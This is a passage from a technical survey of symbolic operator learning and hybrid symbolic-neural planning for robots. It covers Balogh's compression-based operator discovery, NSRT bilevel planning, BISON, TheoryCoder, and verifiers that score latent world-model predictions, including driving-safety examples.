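Balogh's program is simpler, with no neural network and no rewriting. It describes a state as a set of triples such as (John, has, book), each made up of a subject, a relation and a value. An event is a pair of states, one before and one after. The program works only with the difference between them, and starts with four operators that can together describe any difference:

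| Operator | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| SET(e, p, v) | nothing | (e, p, v) |
| UNSET(e, p, v) | (e, p, v) | nothing |
| MOVE_PROP(s, d, p, v) | (s, p, v) | (d, p, v) |
| CHANGE(e, p, v, v′) | (e, p, v) | (e, p, v′) |

In the wake phase, the program searches for a sequence of up to three operators that produces exactly the observed difference. In the sleep phase, it can specialise an operator by fixing its relation. If MOVE_PROP often moves a "has" fact, the program proposes MOVE_PROP_has, which transfers only possessions. It can also merge two operators that often occur one after the other. The phases alternate until no proposal shortens the total description, and then the program removes operators that add more to the description than they save.

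During the search, the program uses a simple count instead of exact code lengths. An explanation costs 1 for choosing an operator and 1 for every slot it has to fill. "John gave Mary the book" then costs:

| Library | Explanation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | MOVE_PROP(John, Mary, has, book) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| With the new operator | MOVE_PROP_has(John, Mary, book) | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Adding MOVE_PROP_has to the library increases the description length by 5, because the operator has three slots, one triple to remove and one to add. Each use shortens the description by 1, so five uses offset the increase. The data contained 110 events of this kind, so the net saving is 110 − 5 = 105.

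"John mailed Mary the book" describes a change in both the book's owner and its location. Encoding this with the generic operators takes two steps, with a total description length of 10. A merged operator for mailing has five slots and a description length of 6. Its advantage is smaller once the program has specialised operators for possession and location, since the two steps then have a total length of only 8.

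### Effects without preconditions

The block scene shows how closely these operators resemble those of STRIPS. Written as triples, unstack(C, A) removes (C, on, A), moves (top, clear) from C to A, and changes what the gripper holds from nothing to C. The generic library needs three steps for this, with a total description length of 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. If unstacking were common, the program could merge the steps into one operator with a remove list and an add list.

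That operator would have no separate preconditions. In the block scene this does little harm, because each of the four handwritten operators deletes all of its own preconditions. A planner could require that every fact on the remove list be true beforehand. But a door has to be unlocked before someone walks through it, and it is still unlocked afterwards. Such a condition never appears in a difference between states, so the program cannot find it.

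In principle, preconditions could improve compression. Balogh's synthetic events involve 24 people, so specifying one of them takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. If only the book's owner can give it away, naming the book also identifies the giver, and those bits aren't needed. Balogh's coding scheme can't omit them because it uses the same number of bits for every choice, whether or not the state before the event allows it.

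The program also receives the state after the event before it chooses an operator, so it explains changes but never has to predict them. Its operators aren't linked to commands a robot could carry out. Ajith and Chamzas start from recorded action numbers, so STRIPS-WM's operators over latent codes have both this link and preconditions.

### Rediscovering Schank's primitives

In 1972 Roger Schank proposed that about eleven primitive actions underlie all descriptions of events. They include ATRANS for transferring possession, PTRANS for moving something, MTRANS for passing on information and INGEST for eating or drinking. Balogh asks whether compression alone would produce the same list.

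On 500 synthetic events, the program found counterparts to ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS in its first round. These three appeared even with only 50 events. The program found INGEST later, but with 500 events the pruning step removed it. It also merged transfer and movement into an operator for mailing. These results show that the search works, but they are weak evidence for Schank's theory, because the templates that generated the events were organised by categories such as transfer, movement and information. Balogh also stresses that the program distinguished telling from giving, since the teller keeps the information, but the templates' before-and-after states already contained that distinction.

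The more important tests use two collections of everyday knowledge. ATOMIC lists the likely causes and consequences of events such as paying someone a compliment, and GLUCOSE explains events in short stories. Balogh took 2,000 events from each and compared the discovered operators with the four generic ones and with seven hand-written Schank primitives. The scores below are in bits per event, now calculated with proper probabilities, and lower is better. The percentages are the share of events that Schank's primitives could explain.

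| Events | Generic | Discovered | Schank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30.9 | 27.6 | 30.1 (81%) |
| ATOMIC | 35.7 | 35.0 | 35.7 (10%) |
| ATOMIC, 400 events held out | 29.7 | 29.6 | 27.6 (10%) |
| GLUCOSE | 33.6 | 32.2 | 38.9 (31%) |

Balogh emphasises that the discovered library explains 100% of the events in every test, but this does not measure the value of the discovered operators, because the library still contains the generic operators, which explain every event by design. Full coverage would not help a planner either, since SET(A, on, B) can put A on B in one step, whatever is on top of A.

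The gain on ATOMIC is 0.7 bits per event, or about 2%. Balogh calls the evidence "decisive" because the total saving is 1,380 bits, which corresponds to odds of 2¹³⁸⁰ to 1. With thousands of events, even a tiny saving per event produces enormous odds. On the held-out events, the gain shrinks to 0.1 bits, and Schank's primitives score best while explaining only a tenth of the events, probably because writing an event out in full takes fewer bits than explaining it with an operator. If so, the score is a poor guide to which operators are real.

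### Names that were already in the data

Balogh used pattern matching to turn ATOMIC's text events into triples, and it classed 77% of the changes as "generic". Most of the relations came from ATOMIC's annotation categories. A note about what someone wants to do next became a "wants" triple, one about a reaction became "feels", and one about a person's character became "is". The three most common discovered operators are CHANGE_wants, CHANGE_feels and CHANGE_is.

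Balogh anticipates the objection that this only groups events by relation, and answers that each operator must save more description length than it adds. On the synthetic data, pruning reduced the library from 24 operators to 14. But an operator that saves one unit per use and adds five can easily pass this test in a sample of 2,000. On ATOMIC, one operator survived with only seven uses.

The usage counts of the discovered operators add up to exactly 2,000 on each of ATOMIC and GLUCOSE. Since the library explained all the events, each event took a single operator, and none of the operators listed for either collection is a merged one. On real text, the program therefore essentially counted how often each relation occurred. It did not use its ability to build complex actions out of simple ones, which made DreamCoder powerful.

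Balogh's boldest claim is that the operators reflect a universal structure of events, because a library learned from one collection works on the other with a loss of less than one bit per event. The loss has to be compared with what there was to lose:

| Library learned from | Tested on | Gain over generic, own library | Gain over generic, transferred library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | ATOMIC | 0.7 | 0.0 |
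| ATOMIC | GLUCOSE | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The GLUCOSE library scores 35.7 on ATOMIC, the same as the generic operators, so none of the benefit remained. About a third remained when the ATOMIC library was applied to GLUCOSE. Some operators, such as SET_has and CHANGE_feels, appear in both libraries, but Balogh converted both collections into the same kind of triples with the same relation names.

The results do not rule out compression as a way to find operators, because these events were short and similar. DreamCoder's success is good evidence that compression can find useful pieces when solutions are long and varied.

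### Getting triples out of a latent state

Joining the program to a JEPA would first require extracting objects and relations from the JEPA's vectors, which have no entry for John or the book. Inside-JEPA's relational channels have a suitable form, but they are wrong too often to be used as facts.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, generalise Balogh's proposal. Their model would learn typed variables together with a small library of mechanisms that apply to any variables of the right types. Training would reward accurate prediction and reuse, and penalise complexity. Learning the variables and mechanisms together matters because a good variable is one whose changes have a short description. They write that no existing method integrates all the parts.

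Their survey includes some methods that come close. DreamCoder learns a library but needs symbolic inputs. NEO applies description length directly to latent states and learns a set of reusable changes, but each change acts on the whole vector. COMET learns modules that act on objects and chooses one for each object, but it handles only interactions between pairs and does not discover the variables itself.

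### Noisy differences

Balogh's search accepts an explanation only if it matches the observed difference exactly. If a perception system gets each fact right 98% of the time, as in the earlier VLM example, it will get all 16 facts of the three-block scene right both before and after an action only about 52% of the time (0.98³²). In the other cases, the program would have to explain changes that never happened.

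*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2011) describes an older method for learning symbolic rules, in which a rule can treat some outcomes as noise instead of explaining them. Each such outcome gets a very low probability, at most 10⁻⁷ in the paper's worked example, so encoding it takes at least 23 bits. The learner adds detail to a rule only if the bits saved by explaining these outcomes outweigh the added complexity. This works when facts are occasionally wrong, but in continuous data every number is noisy at every step.

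*REFACTOR-VLA* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), the closest work so far to Balogh's combination, ran into that problem. The system applies DreamCoder's wake and sleep phases to recordings of a simulated robot arm. It uses a learned latent world model to group short stretches of movement that have similar effects. A library learner then searches for patterns whose reuse shortens the description.

From 200 recordings, the system found three patterns in the wording of the tasks. One of them, the template "pick up X, place in basket", accounted for 55% of the saving. The system found no patterns in the movements themselves, at any of five thresholds for the required saving. Aligning similar movements in time first did not help. Shaik and Venkataraman explain that the world model groups movements by meaning, while the library learner needs identical sequences of symbols, which two real movements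 almost never produce.

The grouping also has limited relevance to operators. Shaik and Venkataraman scored the groups by how well they matched the task each movement came from, and their best version used task labels to train the world model. But picking up a soup can and picking up a milk carton belong to different tasks, even though they should share one operator. Besides, the system aims to learn programs for movement, which have no symbolic preconditions or effects.

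### Paying for what the operators leave out

If operators predict a latent state only approximately, the description also has to include the remaining error, or residual:

D = length(library) + Σ [length(programᵢ) + length(residualᵢ)]

The residual could easily dominate. If the latent state has 192 numbers, as in LeWorldModel, and each error is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the required precision, recording one error takes about 5.4 bits and recording all of them takes about 1,030 bits per event. Fixing the relation in an operator saves roughly one unit per use, while halving every error saves 192 bits. The program would therefore choose operators almost entirely for their numerical fit, and a change in the lighting could affect the choice more than whether C is on A. The size of this effect depends on the required precision, which someone would have to choose.

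DreamCoder penalises continuous parameters when it fits curves, so its formulas have no more of them than the data justify. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) applies a similar trade-off to a JEPA. The predictor is the sum of a short formula and a neural correction, and training penalises both the complexity of the formula and the size of the correction. SJEPA learns continuous equations, with no objects or discrete operators, and Huang tested it only on simulated pendulums.

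Training the encoder and the formula together, without a neural correction, gave formulas with an average complexity score of 4.7. Fitting a formula to an ordinary JEPA after training gave a score of 26.0 and less accurate long-run predictions. This supports the idea that states and their rules of change should be learned together. But when Huang removed the safeguards against collapse and trained only on single steps, the encoder collapsed and the formula predicted that nothing changes. Balogh's objective would have the same weakness if it could alter the encoder, because it could then erase the differences between states that the operators are meant to explain.

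The penalty on the neural correction matters too. In another test, Huang left air resistance out of the terms available to the formula. With the penalty, the neural part contributed about 6% of the predicted motion (measured by squared size) and closely matched what the formula had missed. Without the penalty, its share rose to 56%, and it modeled much of what the formula could have expressed. A hybrid with discrete operators would need a similar penalty, or the neural part could make the operators irrelevant.

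### A neural rival

Balogh compares the discovered operators only with other sets of operators. A convincing test of the full combination would give a purely neural predictor the same latent states and compare how well the two predict changes held out from training. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) took this approach with the Apperception Engine, a program that builds symbolic theories to explain sequences of sensor readings. The engine predicted later readings, reconstructed earlier ones and filled in gaps significantly better than neural networks did. Its test domains included simple tunes and sequences from intelligence tests, where short exact rules are likely to exist.

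The neural predictors did better on the pendulums. In the test with air resistance, Huang also fitted a formula with every correct term available. The fit recovered the right equation, with coefficients off by 2% to 7%, but its long-run prediction error was still about 27 times the neural network's.

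## Planning with symbols outside and continuous models inside

An operator can be useful without predicting movements accurately. In bilevel planning, operators only determine the order of actions, and a continuous model works out the movements. The method comes from task and motion planning, a branch of robotics that combines STRIPS-style planners with programs that compute collision-free movements.

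The continuous level determines whatever the operators leave open. For example, put-down(C) does not specify where on the table C should go, and pick-up(A) does not specify how the fingers should close around A. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) calls a sequence of operators with such gaps a plan skeleton. The skeleton for putting A on B is unstack(C, A), put-down(C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B).

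### How the two levels work together

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning*, describe a common version of the procedure:

1. Compute the symbolic state from the measured positions of the objects. For example, on(C, A) is true if C rests on top of A.
2. Search for a skeleton that leads from this state to the goal.
3. For the next operator in the skeleton, draw continuous values from a sampler, such as a grasp for C.
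4. Simulate the action to get the new positions.
5. Compute the symbolic state from those positions and compare it with the one the operator predicts. If they match, continue with the next operator. If not, draw new values.
6. After a fixed number of failed draws, go back one operator and choose again there. When no choices remain, search for another skeleton.

The robot moves only once a whole plan has passed. Step 5 saves a lot of work because many failures show up immediately. If C slips out of the gripper in the simulation, the planner doesn't need to try grasps for A.

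### Learning both levels from the same recordings

In most task and motion planners, people write the operators and often the samplers and the simulator too. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition Models for Bilevel Planning*, Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2021) learn all three from recorded transitions, though people still supply the predicates. Their Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition Model, or NSRT, is a lifted operator with two small neural networks attached. One predicts where the objects will be after an action, and the other proposes actions.

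The program first groups the transitions by their effects. It compares the facts before and after each action, and puts two transitions in the same group if their changes are identical after renaming the objects. For example, unstacking C from A and unstacking A from B go in the same group. Each group becomes one NSRT, so the data determine the number of NSRTs.

To find the preconditions, the program looks at the facts that held before each transition in a group. It keeps only facts about the objects whose facts changed, renames those objects, and takes the intersection. Suppose the group contains these two transitions:

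- C comes off A, and A is on the table: on(x, y), clear(x), handempty, ontable(y)
- A comes off B, and B is on C: on(x, y), clear(x), handempty

The intersection is on(x, y), clear(x), handempty, which matches the handwritten precondition of unstack. If every recorded tower had only two blocks, the intersection would also contain ontable(y), and the planner would never unstack a taller tower. The method also assumes that each set of effects has only one set of preconditions. Those preconditions cannot include an object that matters but does not change, like the tap that fills a jug.

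The transition network takes the motor command and the measurements of the objects named in the operator, and predicts those objects' new measurements. All other objects stay where they are, which is a continuous version of the STRIPS convention. The network's training targets are measured positions, so it cannot collapse as a JEPA can.

The sampler learns from the commands in its own group, so it proposes commands that tend to produce that group's effects. It outputs the centre and spread of a Gaussian, which can fit those commands poorly. For example, if a robot can grip a block from the left or the right, the average of the two may be a grip that fails. Another network therefore checks each proposal, and the sampler draws up to ten times until a proposal passes.

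Collisions can involve any object in the scene, so a separate graph neural network predicts which objects would cause a failure. This prediction also guides the symbolic search. In one example, the robot has to place a red block in a region that a green block partly obstructs. No predicate records the obstruction, so the first skeleton has a single step, and it fails. The planner can then add a precondition that the green block must not cause a failure. Only an action that affects the green block can satisfy this precondition, so the next skeleton has four steps and moves the green block away first.

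### Results in four robot domains

Chitnis and colleagues tested NSRTs in four simulated domains. The training data came from 700 runs of a simple scripted policy that pursued no goal. It included up to 12,000 transitions in the painting domain and up to 7,000 in the others. The hard test tasks had more objects than the training data, and tasks could take up to 60 actions. The planner had three seconds per task. The table gives the percentage of easy and hard tasks solved.

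| Domain | Full system | Without learned samplers | Without learned samplers or symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks in regions along a line | 98 / 85 | 96 / 46 | 71 / 0 |
| Serving drinks | 99 / 90 | 72 / 33 | 0 / 2 |
| Building towers | 95 / 80 | 90 / 53 | 63 / 9 |
| Painting and storing objects | 100 / 90 | 85 / 0 | 5 / 0 |

In the last two columns, the planner drew its actions from the scripted policy. The symbols clearly matter, but on hard tasks the planner also needs samplers that target a particular effect.

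Another version carried out the first symbolic plan it found without simulating it. It matched the full system at building towers but did worse in the other three domains, where the predicates omit something important, such as the weight of cups, some of which are too heavy to lift.

All of these systems received exact measurements of every object, not images. Chitnis and colleagues suggest combining NSRTs with predicates learned from images. A latent world model could in principle replace the transition network, but the planner would then have to read the predicates from predicted latent states to check each step.

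### The sampling budget

How many samples does a planner need? Suppose a sampler proposes a workable value 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten tries works is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.972

and the chance that six independent steps all succeed is

0.972⁶ ≈ 0.84

This depends on checking each step separately. If the planner could only test complete plans, a random plan would work with probability 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, and the chance that at least one of ten tries would succeed is less than 1%. The planner would need to try about 1,370 complete plans on average, compared with 20 single-step samples when it checks each step.

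Chitnis and colleagues allowed only one simulated attempt per skeleton and found this sufficient because their networks were accurate. This is demanding for long plans, since a 60-step plan with 99% success per step has only a 55% chance of working on the first attempt. The network that filters the proposals probably helps a lot by rejecting many bad values before the simulation starts.

### When one choice spoils a later one

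The 84% figure depends on steps not affecting one another. Suppose putting C in half of its free places leaves no room for the fingers around A. These places all pass the check after put-down(C), because C is on the table, the hand is empty and nothing is on top of A, but pick-up(A) then fails with every grasp the planner tries.

If a six-step plan contains this pair of steps and the planner cannot go back and change C, the plan's chance of success falls from 84% to 42%. A thousand samples per step would raise it only to 50%.

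Backtracking solves this easily when the bad choice was the previous one, but it becomes slow when the bad choice was made earlier. If step 1 makes step 6 impossible and steps 2 to 5 each have ten workable values, the planner may try 10⁴ combinations before it returns to step 1.

Sung, Wang and Stone (2022), in *Learning to Correct Mistakes*, measured this cost with a simulated robot that packs objects into a cabinet open on one side. An object near the opening can block all the later ones. In a second task, the robot has to move boxes aside to fetch a target box while keeping its way back clear. The figures are the average number of nodes the search visited.

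| Task | Backtracking one step at a time | Learned jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 10 objects | 4,414 | 2,062–2,638 |
| Packing 11 objects | 12,098 | 5,350–7,109 |
| Packing 12 objects | 34,719 | 15,139–31,824 |
| Clearing a path | about 210,000 | 425–2,615 |

Each extra object nearly triples the work of ordinary backtracking. The last column shows four versions of a network that predicts which earlier step to revise. The training labels come from ordinary backtracking. When the search gets past a dead end, the program compares the new placements with the old ones and labels the first step that differs as the one to revise.

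In the packing task, the networks identified this step correctly in only 39% to 44% of cases. An imperfect guess can still save a lot of work by skipping steps that had nothing to do with the failure. The packing networks had trained only on problems with ten objects, and the weakest version saved very little work on problems with twelve.

### Skeletons that no movement can carry out

Sometimes no values work, even though the skeleton satisfies every precondition. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a burner where a kettle is standing. Three objects may not all fit in the box meant for them. Or the only grasp that gets an object off a shelf may not work for placing it on the stove, and there may be no free surface where the robot can change its grip.

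A domain has the downward refinement property if every symbolic plan can be turned into movements. Shakey's planner relied on this property, but Garrett and colleagues write that it rarely holds in practice, because predicates leave out geometry.

More predicates can help. In a painting domain used by Silver and colleagues (2021), an object needs a side grasp to go on a shelf and can go into an open box with a top grasp. If the only predicate is holding(x), the planner may choose the wrong grasp and not detect the error until several steps later. With separate predicates for the two grasps, picking up becomes two operators, and the symbolic search chooses the right one. Programs that invent predicates can find some of these distinctions, but nobody could list a predicate for every way objects might obstruct each other.

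Task and motion planners therefore repair their plans in other ways. The procedure above finds a skeleton first and then looks for values, which makes sense when symbolic search is fast and checking movements is slow. Other planners sample many grasps and positions in advance, and give the symbolic planner only those that work. If it finds no plan, they sample more. A third group checks the geometry during the symbolic search and drops impossible branches early.

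Many planners also record failures. Once the planner has found that the pot and the kettle do not fit on the burner together, it can reject every later skeleton that requires both to be there at once.

None of this lets a planner prove that a skeleton is impossible. In the earlier calculation, ten samples miss a workable step about 3% of the time. Silver and colleagues' planner never returns to a skeleton it has abandoned, so it can miss a solution. A planner can avoid this by returning to old skeletons indefinitely, but that takes more computation.

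The samplers also need careful design, because a random position in three-dimensional space has zero probability of lying exactly on a tabletop. The sampler has to choose a point on the surface and then compute how the arm can reach it.

### How well bilevel planning scales

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KinDER*, compared 13 planning and learning methods in eight simulated environments. Bilevel planning had the highest average success rate, 57%. GPT-5.2 came second with 43% when it planned with the same skills and had examples in its prompt. But bilevel planning got much worse as the number of objects grew. In a task where the robot presses buttons, some of them only within reach of a stick, the results were:

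| Buttons | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| Planning time | 1.5 s | 19 s | 28 s | 38 s |

It also solved only 8% and 1% of the tasks in two flat environments with realistic contact and momentum. The best method in both was a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that turns images and instructions directly into motor commands. It solved 50% and 43% after training on demonstrations of the tasks. In the first environment, the robot can sometimes push an obstacle aside with the object it is holding. A planner that treats picking and placing as separate steps may never generate a plan that does this.

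The accuracy of the continuous model matters too. A purely continuous planner averaged 32% with the exact simulator and 8% with a transition network learned from demonstrations. Huang and colleagues also point out that bilevel planning takes engineering effort, since people had to write the skills and predicates for each environment.

### Newer divisions of labour

Three newer systems replace some of these parts. BISON, from *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), replaces the symbolic search with learned rules. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neural transition model with a program that a language model writes. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find the facts and a language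 model to guide the symbolic search.

| System | What chooses the order of actions | What works out the details | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSRTs | Search over learned operators | Learned samplers and transition networks | Predicates |
| BISON | Learned rules, without search | A small network that outputs motor commands | Predicates, operators, demonstrations |
| TheoryCoder (Ahmed and colleagues) | Search over handwritten operators | Search in a Python world model | Predicates, operators |
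| Household agent (Albinhassan and colleagues) | Search guided by a language model | Actions built into the simulator | Operators, exploration skills |

### Rules instead of search

BISON learns its rules by working backwards through demonstrations. If a set of facts g must hold after action a, the facts that must hold before it are

(g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

provided that a deletes nothing in g. STRIPS reasoned backwards in much the same way. Applying this to the plan for putting A on B and replacing the blocks with variables gives four rules for any unmet goal on(x, y):

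| Priority | If these facts hold | Then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | holding(x), clear(y) | stack(x, y) |
| 2 | ontable(x), clear(x), clear(y), handempty | pick-up(x) |
| 3 | holding(z), ontable(x), clear(x), clear(y) | put-down(z) |
| 4 | on(z, x), clear(z), ontable(x), clear(y), handempty | unstack(z, x) |

BISON always uses the first rule that applies. If someone puts C back on A halfway through, rule 4 applies again and BISON does not need to replan. But if D is on C and C is on A, no rule applies, so the system needs another demonstration. Chen and colleagues prove that a finite number of demonstrations is enough for any number of objects, as long as the parts of the goal can be achieved in any order and each part needs only a limited set of rules. The proof does not cover the goal of having C on A and A on B, because the order of its parts matters.

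A graph neural network with fewer than 33,000 parameters turns the chosen action into motor commands. BISON trained on 200 demonstrations with three objects in each of eight simulated environments. On tasks with one to ten objects, it succeeded 79% of the time on average, ranging from 54% to 99% depending on the environment. In tests without motor control, its rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while LAMA, a standard planner given 100 seconds, struggled with a few hundred. Unlike BISON, though, LAMA had no demonstrations to learn from.

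BISON is fast partly because it assumes a version of the downward refinement property. It has no continuous world model for testing plans, so it would detect the kettle on the burner only if a predicate described it. Like the NSRT system, it receives object-level states instead of images.

### A world model written as a program

TheoryCoder plays grid games such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into holes. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and up to ten random moves, and writes a Python program that predicts the next state after each key press. For each operator in the skeleton, the planner tries sequences of key presses in this program until the operator's effects hold. If the real game then differs from the program's predictions, GPT-4o uses the wrong predictions to correct the program.

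The games are discrete, but the same search can run with or without a skeleton, so they show how much planning time a skeleton can save. On the second level of Sokoban, planning took 0.4 seconds with the skeleton and 150 seconds without it. On the first level, it took 25 seconds with the skeleton, while the search without one reached the 500-second limit. In a maze game, the skeleton made planning 7 to 14 times as fast on the two levels where both versions finished.

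In Sokoban, too, early choices can spoil later ones. A player pushing one box into a hole can trap another in a corner on the way. Ahmed and colleagues solved this by manually adding "no box is stuck" to the effects of the operator for storing a box. The lower search then rejects any sequence of key presses that traps a box.

TheoryCoder needed one call to GPT-4o for all five Sokoban levels. OpenAI's o1, planning directly, used 25 calls and solved one level. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, o1 failed 4 of 13 levels even when its prompt contained the correct rules and a winning skeleton. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current language models plan.

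### A household agent

Albinhassan and colleagues' household agent starts from camera images. A vision-language model decides where to look and which containers to open, and proposes facts such as inside(apple, fridge). A separate program accepts a proposed fact about an object's location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it.

A language model then writes the plan, but a program blocks every word that could not lead to an applicable action. In the three-block scene, if the model has written "pick-up(", the only possible continuation is B, because C covers A and is not on the table. This guarantees that each action's preconditions hold, but not that the plan reaches the goal, so a tree search compares possible continuations using standard planning heuristics.

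The agent was tested in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, with language models of three sizes. It completed 94.5% to 99.5% of the tasks in the first and 90.3% to 97.8% in the second. With the largest model, the contributions of the two parts were:

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| With blocked words | 98.5% | 32.3% |
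| With tree search | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| With both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

ALFWorld needs both, probably because its plans can have up to 30 actions, compared with eight in VirtualHome. The same model succeeded on 62.5% and 26.9% of the tasks when it chose each action directly from images, but it did not have the operators. The main comparisons also leave out an ordinary symbolic planner, which might do just as well once the facts are known.

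Most of the remaining failures came from perception, for example when the agent overlooked a fork that blended into the table. Refinement failures are rare because the simulators carry out actions such as picking up an apple without motion planning.

The agent settles on a single symbolic state before it plans, so a missed object can ruin the plan. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a household planner that keeps a probability for each visual fact instead. On the hardest tasks in the paper's benchmark, this planner succeeded 66.7% of the time, while a planner that used a vision-language model to determine the facts solved none.

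## Using symbols to check, score or switch a continuous model

In bilevel planning, symbols determine the order of a robot's actions. In other hybrids, a continuous model predicts what will happen, and symbols are used only to check its predictions, score them against a goal, or select which continuous model to use. These hybrids don't search over operators, so nobody has to write or learn them. Most depend instead on a decoder, a network that reads facts from a predicted latent state. The new risk is that a planner searching for predictions with good scores will also find the ones that the decoder misreads.

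### Checking imagined outcomes

Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *EV-WM*, add a check of this kind to a model like DINO-WM. A separate network turns the predicted latent state into events, such as "the drawer is open" or "the object is on its target", along with distances and a probability of success. A verifier combines these into a score:

S = S_task + 0.5 S_semantic + 0.25 S_physical − 0.1U

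S_task measures progress towards the goal. S_semantic measures how well the events fit the rules of the task, such as the order of its subgoals, and S_physical whether the distances and contacts are plausible. U is a penalty for uncertain predictions. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find the actions with the lowest

J = w · C − S

where C is the usual latent distance to the goal and w is its weight.

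A program computes the training labels from the simulator's exact state, so nobody has to label images. A real robot would need another source of labels.

In one test, the planner steers a point through a maze to a random goal.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Latent distance only | 90% |
| With verifier, w = 1 | 84% |
| With verifier, w = 5 | 92% |
| With verifier, w = 10 | 94% |
| With verifier, w = 20 | 88% |

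When the verifier's score dominates (w = 1), the planner does worse than with no verifier. The four-point gain is also the best result from four weights tried on the same task, so it may be partly luck.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the verifier ranks a successful stretch of movement above an unsuccessful one 99.4% of the time. The planner found action sequences that the verifier scored higher than the recorded demonstration in 89.5% of 200 cases. But when the simulated robot carried out the planner's sequences, it succeeded 75 times out of 100, compared with 87 for the demonstrations. The higher scores came at least partly from the verifier's errors.

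Wang and colleagues therefore add a gate that keeps the demonstration unless the planner's sequence scores higher by a reliable margin. With the gate, the robot succeeded 88 times in 100. One extra success is too small a difference to count as an improvement, and on a new task the robot would have no demonstration to fall back on.

High ranking accuracy is little protection because a search may encounter far more failures than successes. Suppose a decoder recognises 99% of successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failures. If half of the candidates work, 99% of those it accepts are real successes. If only one candidate in a thousand works, the share is

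0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09

The cross-entropy method makes this worse, because it goes on to draw more sequences close to those that the decoder misread.

Improving the candidates helps more than improving the check. For the task of placing a wine bottle on a rack, Wang and colleagues trained a policy to propose movements, using the simulator's true outcome as the reward. The verifier then chose between the policy's top two proposals or kept the demonstration. This succeeded in 70 of 100 attempts, and in 97 when every attempt ended with a fixed nine-step downward movement. With the same ending, always taking the policy's first proposal succeeded in 96.

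### A block on the edge of a drawer

A small example shows where a decoder's errors can come from. Suppose the goal is in(block, drawer). The block is a 4 cm cube, and the drawer is 30 cm wide and 18 cm deep inside, with walls 6 cm high. A program labels the training data with a simple distance rule, similar to one that Wang and colleagues describe. The program counts the block as in the drawer if the block's centre is close enough to the centre of the drawer's floor.

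When the block is in a back corner, its centre is 13 cm to the side, 7 cm back and 2 cm up:

√(13² + 7² + 2²) ≈ 14.9 cm

When it lies on top of the front wall, its centre is 9 cm forward and 8 cm up:

√(9² + 8²) ≈ 12.0 cm

Any threshold that accepts the corner also accepts the edge. A decoder can learn such a threshold perfectly and still be wrong about the drawer, and testing it against the same labels will not reveal the error.

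Wang and colleagues avoid such labels for overall success by using the simulator's test. For the wine rack, the bottle must be inside the target region and touching the rack. Contact alone would not be enough in the drawer example, because a block on the wall is touching the drawer.

Even with correct labels, the decoder may confuse the two outcomes if the gripper hides the block from the camera. Say the planner compares these two rollouts:

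| Predicted outcome | C | S | J with w = 1 | J with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the edge | 0.30 | 0.93 | −0.63 | 2.07 |
| Block inside | 0.28 | 0.90 | −0.62 | 1.90 |

With w = 1, the planner chooses the edge. With w = 10, it chooses the inside, because here the latent distance does not share the decoder's error. Raising w would not help if the block's position barely affected the latent distance either, a weakness that Hu and colleagues found in latent planners.

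After the movement, the robot takes a new image, which corrects a wrong prediction about where the block would land. But the decoder may misread the real image in the same way, and the robot would then try to close the drawer with the block still on the edge. A sensor that measures whether the drawer has closed fully could reveal the mistake without the decoder.

### Dangerous actions missing from the data

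In automated driving, the most serious error is to classify a dangerous action as safe. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* presents NeSyWM, which adds symbolic risk variables and rules to a predictor like LeWorldModel's. A safety shield compares the estimated risks with calibrated thresholds, and people can trace its decisions.

A test built in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, lists the routes and speeds a planner could have chosen at each recorded moment and how safe each would have been over a short period. A model trained only on positive examples reached a very low validation loss but still classified many dangerous actions as safe. Training with the symbolic rules reduced these errors substantially.

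Training data alone can matter a great deal. *RISE* (2026) compares identical driving models trained with and without CounterDrive, a collection of counterfactual driving examples. The model trained without it ranked a hazardous situation above a safe one in 49% to 52% of pairs, no better than chance, compared with 93% to 96% for the model trained with it. The test examples were also counterfactual, which favours the model trained on CounterDrive, but a planner also chooses among counterfactual actions.

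The error can also arise in the world model, before decoding. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, describe an "optimistic bias" in world models trained only on safe expert driving. If such a model wrongly predicts a clear road after a dangerous turn, a decoder that outputs "no collision" has read the prediction correctly, so better predicates cannot fix the error.

Some systems check predictions without handwritten rules. *LSRE* (2025) uses a vision-language model to train a risk estimator on a driving model's latent state, which makes the check fast enough to run in real time. *ω-EVA* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) feeds the imagined latent outcome of a robot policy's proposed action back to the policy before the robot acts. This needs no symbolic vocabulary, but without named conditions, people have a harder time seeing why the system rejected an action.

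### Scoring with a formula

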